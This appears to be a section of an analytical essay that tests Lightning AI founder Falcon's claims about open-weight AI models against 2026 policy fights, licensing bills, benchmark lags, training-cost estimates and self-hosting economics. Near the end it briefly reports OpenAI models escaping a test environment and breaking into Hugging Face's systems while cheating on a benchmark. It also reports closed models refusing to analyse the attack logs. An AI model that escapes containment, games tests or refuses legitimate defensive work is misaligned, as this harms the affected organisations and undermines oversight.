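All these arguments came up again in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download for free. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models to prevent a crippling cyber incident and protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Officials also accused Chinese laboratories of building their models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

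On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Lightning AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250, including Lightning AI, as well as OpenAI and Google, which signed over the first weekend after abstaining at first. Anthropic is on neither list. Only organisations signed, so the letter is evidence of Lightning AI's position and not a personal statement by Falcon.

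The signatories concede the main objection. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them on release, and that others will find it hard to trace or reverse modified versions. They reply with arguments about defenders and public scrutiny, and add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
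- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules, without restricting distillation in general.

The signatories never mention China or Kimi K3, and they don't repeat Falcon's principle. They come closest when they call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. A company could sign this and still accept government tests for the most powerful models. That may be why OpenAI could sign. It had told Axios, for *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, that it wanted a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly.

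Anthropic's absence attracted attention. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had already warned of regulatory capture, was among those who now accused the company of using safety to protect its business, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that it had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He admitted that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition, but said it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Falcon had made a similar point about the limits of American law when he brought up the UAE.

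Amodei also called for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing proposal goes further than his 2025 request to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, at the time he wanted developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks.

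Amodei also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that with a capable enough model, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to show whether a particular model was dangerous. Testing addresses Harris's problem better than Falcon's principle does, because a tester can look for a dangerous ability without knowing every use of the model. But Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. Without global testing, Falcon's question about the UAE would also apply to China.

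### Would Congress license models?

The US government was already moving towards reviewing AI models before release when Kimi K3 came out. Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The process was less voluntary in practice. Forlini reported that in June the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, and that OpenAI worked "very closely" with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

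Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile written their own bill. It would require a detailed plan for federal oversight to be sent to Congress within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. The plan could include licensing, but the bill itself would not impose it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

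One bill now before Congress would license models outright. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two proposals in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

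| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer needs approval first | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |

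If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but one subject only to a blocking power can go ahead. For open weights, a blocking power is useful only if officials use it before the release.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even though it isn't a full licensing scheme. Under it, regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a disclosure law. The July version would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the government, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

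All three proposals would regulate the technology, which Falcon thinks governments should leave alone. None has become law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

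## Have Falcon's claims about open models held up, and do they serve his business?

In his May 2025 DataCamp interview, Falcon predicted that all AI models would end up open and said the best had been open since DeepSeek's R1. He also said that closed developers exaggerated the cost of training, that better science would beat more hardware, and that data, not the model, protects a company.

### Were the best models already open?

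In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, the first open-weight reasoning model to come near OpenAI's. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026), who used to work at Lightning AI, found that R1's weights became public 130 days after a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

By the time of Falcon's interview, OpenAI had a better model, o3. On a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, o3 scores 147, and the improved R1 that DeepSeek published nine days after the interview scores 142. R1 also trailed on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML 11 months after o1's preview came out.

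Falcon was wrong in 2025, though he would be less wrong today. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They also write that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

### Will they all end up open?

It's too early to call this forecast wrong, but the gap has not been closing steadily. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

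Epoch AI's averages don't show the gap closing either. They rose from three months in October 2025 to four for the period since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) shows the risk of relying on a single trend line. The company extended a line through one index and found that the gap between open and closed models would vanish on that date. It didn't mean the prediction very seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

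An open model can still be the best at a particular task. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a contest where developers vote on website code. But Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on professional knowledge work. If those points work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will continue to keep up in some areas but not all.

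The bigger problem for Falcon's forecast is money. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Rhodium that China's main model businesses earn about $10.7 billion a year combined, against $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. When another company's cloud hosts a Chinese open-weight model, it usually pays the developer nothing, though Moonshot is trying to get a 30% share. A developer that isn't paid has a good reason to keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Companies that make their money elsewhere, such as Amazon and Meta, can better afford to give models away, but they can also switch to closed models, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

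### What does training cost?

People who argue about the cost of training often mean different things by "training". Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular task, can be very cheap. Ten minutes on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour costs 33 cents, but that doesn't include what somebody already paid to train the original model.

For a model trained from scratch, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

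cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A suitable GPU can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 25% of that speed in practice (its utilisation) and costs $2 an hour, the training would take 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $9 million. The same calculation gives roughly $150 million for GPT-5, though the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for that model is much less certain.

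Falcon has some support here. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. But outsiders made those estimates, so they don't show that closed developers exaggerated anything.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs made up 12% of the spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. A closed developer that says a new model costs billions and a rival that quotes a few million for its final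 run may therefore both be telling the truth.

AI developers that trail the leaders can save money by learning from them which ideas work. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models may cost a tenth as much to train. Even so, the developers of open models are raising money as if training were expensive. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and DeepSeek was raising two rounds of about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) each, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

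### Can better science replace hardware?

Falcon's example was that a model with 1 billion weights would match one with 70 billion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms improve enough each year for developers to reach the same ability with about a sixth of the computation.

The computation for training is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model 70 times smaller, trained on the same text, uses a seventieth of the computation. Progress at Ho's rate would make up for this in 2.4 years (6²·⁴ ≈ 70). If the developer also cuts the text 70-fold, the computation falls 4,900-fold and catching up would take 4.7 years. These rough estimates are optimistic, since small models have less room to store facts and may not benefit fully from every new method. Still, it's plausible that a model with 1 billion weights will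 match one with 70 billion that is a few years older.

A smaller model won't match a 70-billion-parameter model of the same age, because the larger model's developer can use the same science. In September 2026, the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. The leading open models have also grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, notes that it needs powerful hardware.

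The best evidence for Falcon's claims comes from two models released in July 2025. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B a score of 146 and xAI's closed Grok 4 a score of 147, a difference well within the margin of error. It estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation. That estimate is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, xAI gained very little from the extra computation.

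Kaplan agrees that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. But he also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which used most of OpenAI's computing budget. So Falcon's contrast between science and hardware is misleading, since a laboratory with more chips can also do more science. Leading the field also keeps getting more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times what GPT-4's did.

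### Is data what protects a company?

Falcon told VentureBeat in 2023 that success would depend on "what data you have", not on the model or the techniques. He's probably right about businesses that use AI. If every bank can download the same model, a bank with better fraud records can fine-tune a better fraud detector.

The claim is weaker for the companies that make the models, because a rival can get some of the value of their data without seeing it. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's models. Keeping the original dataset private wouldn't prevent such collection.

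Techniques also seem to be worth protecting. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the information may have been about data, but a company that believed only data mattered would have little need to hide so much about how its research was going.

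### Falcon's two standards of openness

In 2023 Falcon criticized OpenAI for a report that nobody could reproduce, and said that in his own papers he told readers "exactly what the data is". In 2025 he called weights without training data "pretty good" and said that lawsuits made it unfeasible to release the data. Nearly every leading open-weight model fails to meet his 2023 standard.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. In 2023 Falcon complained about presenting a product as research, and in the same interview he advised companies to defend their data. He seems to have applied different rules to papers and products all along. Published weights also give outsiders a good deal that OpenAI withheld, since anyone can repeat a test on exactly the same model.

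The excuse about lawsuits is harder to reconcile with his criticism of OpenAI. If the risk of being sued justifies Meta's silence about its data, it also justifies OpenAI's, and Schmidt had suspected from the start that this was one of OpenAI's reasons. "Unfeasible" is also too strong, since the Allen Institute released the data for OLMo, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. These are public or non-profit bodies, which have less to lose from helping competitors. A company could release its data too, but on Falcon's own theory it would be giving away the one thing that protects it.

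### When is it cheaper to host a model?

By 2025 Falcon was telling customers to stop paying by the token and to host open models on Lightning instead. A token is a piece of text, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Whether his advice saves money depends on how many tokens a customer uses. A rented machine costs the same however much it produces, so:

break-even (millions of tokens an hour) = hourly price of the machine ÷ price per million tokens

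At $20 an hour and $2 per million tokens, the answer is 10 million tokens an hour. Below that, paying by the token is cheaper. Twenty dollars is a reasonable price for a machine with eight GPUs, since Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 for each GPU-hour. ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) lists what developers charged for output in July 2026:

| Service the customer would stop paying for | Price per million tokens | Break-even at $20 an hour |
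|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 | 0.4 million tokens an hour |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 1.3 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 4.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | 23 million |

The advice looks best for a customer who now uses Fable, provided an open model can do the same job, and worst for someone who already buys a cheap open model from its developer. To reach the V4-Pro break-even of 23 million tokens an hour, a machine would have to generate about 6,400 every second without a break. However, DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold in August, according to Mozilla. If V4-Pro's price rose by that much, the break-even would fall to between 5 and 10 million tokens an hour.

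The table may also understate the cost of self-hosting, because one machine may not be enough. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100, the chip Voltage Park bought, holds 80 gigabytes, so the customer needs at least 18 chips. That takes three machines at $60 an hour, which raises Kimi's break-even to 4 million tokens. Idle time also adds to the cost. A company that rents a machine all week but uses it for only 40 of the 168 hours must get 4.2 times as much out of it in each of those hours.

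Someone also has to keep an open model running. In a survey for Mozilla, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Their most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, and almost a quarter mentioned the difficulty of deployment. Lightning sells software for deploying models and keeping them running.

Some customers choose open models for reasons other than price. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

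### Falcon's interest

"My company is not competitive with OpenAI," Falcon told VentureBeat in 2023, "so we don't really care." That was fair when Lightning mostly sold tools for training models, but it stopped being true once he was asking OpenAI's customers to move to Lightning. At first, the company stood to gain from open models mainly through its software. Since merging with Voltage Park, it also owns GPUs and rents them out, and hosts seldom have to pay for the open models they run.

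Lightning AI is not the only company whose position on open models fits its business. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models nobody else has. The pattern has exceptions, since OpenAI and Google both signed the 2026 open letter.

Falcon also called AI infrastructure a bubble in 2025, months before he merged his company with Voltage Park, which owned thousands of GPUs. In his SuperDataScience interview, he distinguished Voltage Park, which he said had no debt, from other GPU clouds. He compared their debts to the mortgage crisis because their loans depend on start-ups that may not pay their bills. Having no debt makes the merger less reckless than it sounds, but it only helps a company survive a crash. Rents would still fall for every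 owner if too many GPUs came onto the market, and Falcon expects to start borrowing in the next few years anyway.

He gave PyTorch Lightning away before he had a company, so he didn't invent his enthusiasm for open source to rent out chips. But this is better evidence of his support for open tools than for open models, and he acknowledges that he now has to make the business profitable and take it public.

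One of his claims goes against his interest. If a model with 1 billion weights could replace one with 70 billion, each customer would need far fewer GPUs, unless cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Having an interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for figures from someone else. For his advice on hosting, the most important figure is the number of tokens a customer uses in an hour, which customers can get from their own bills.
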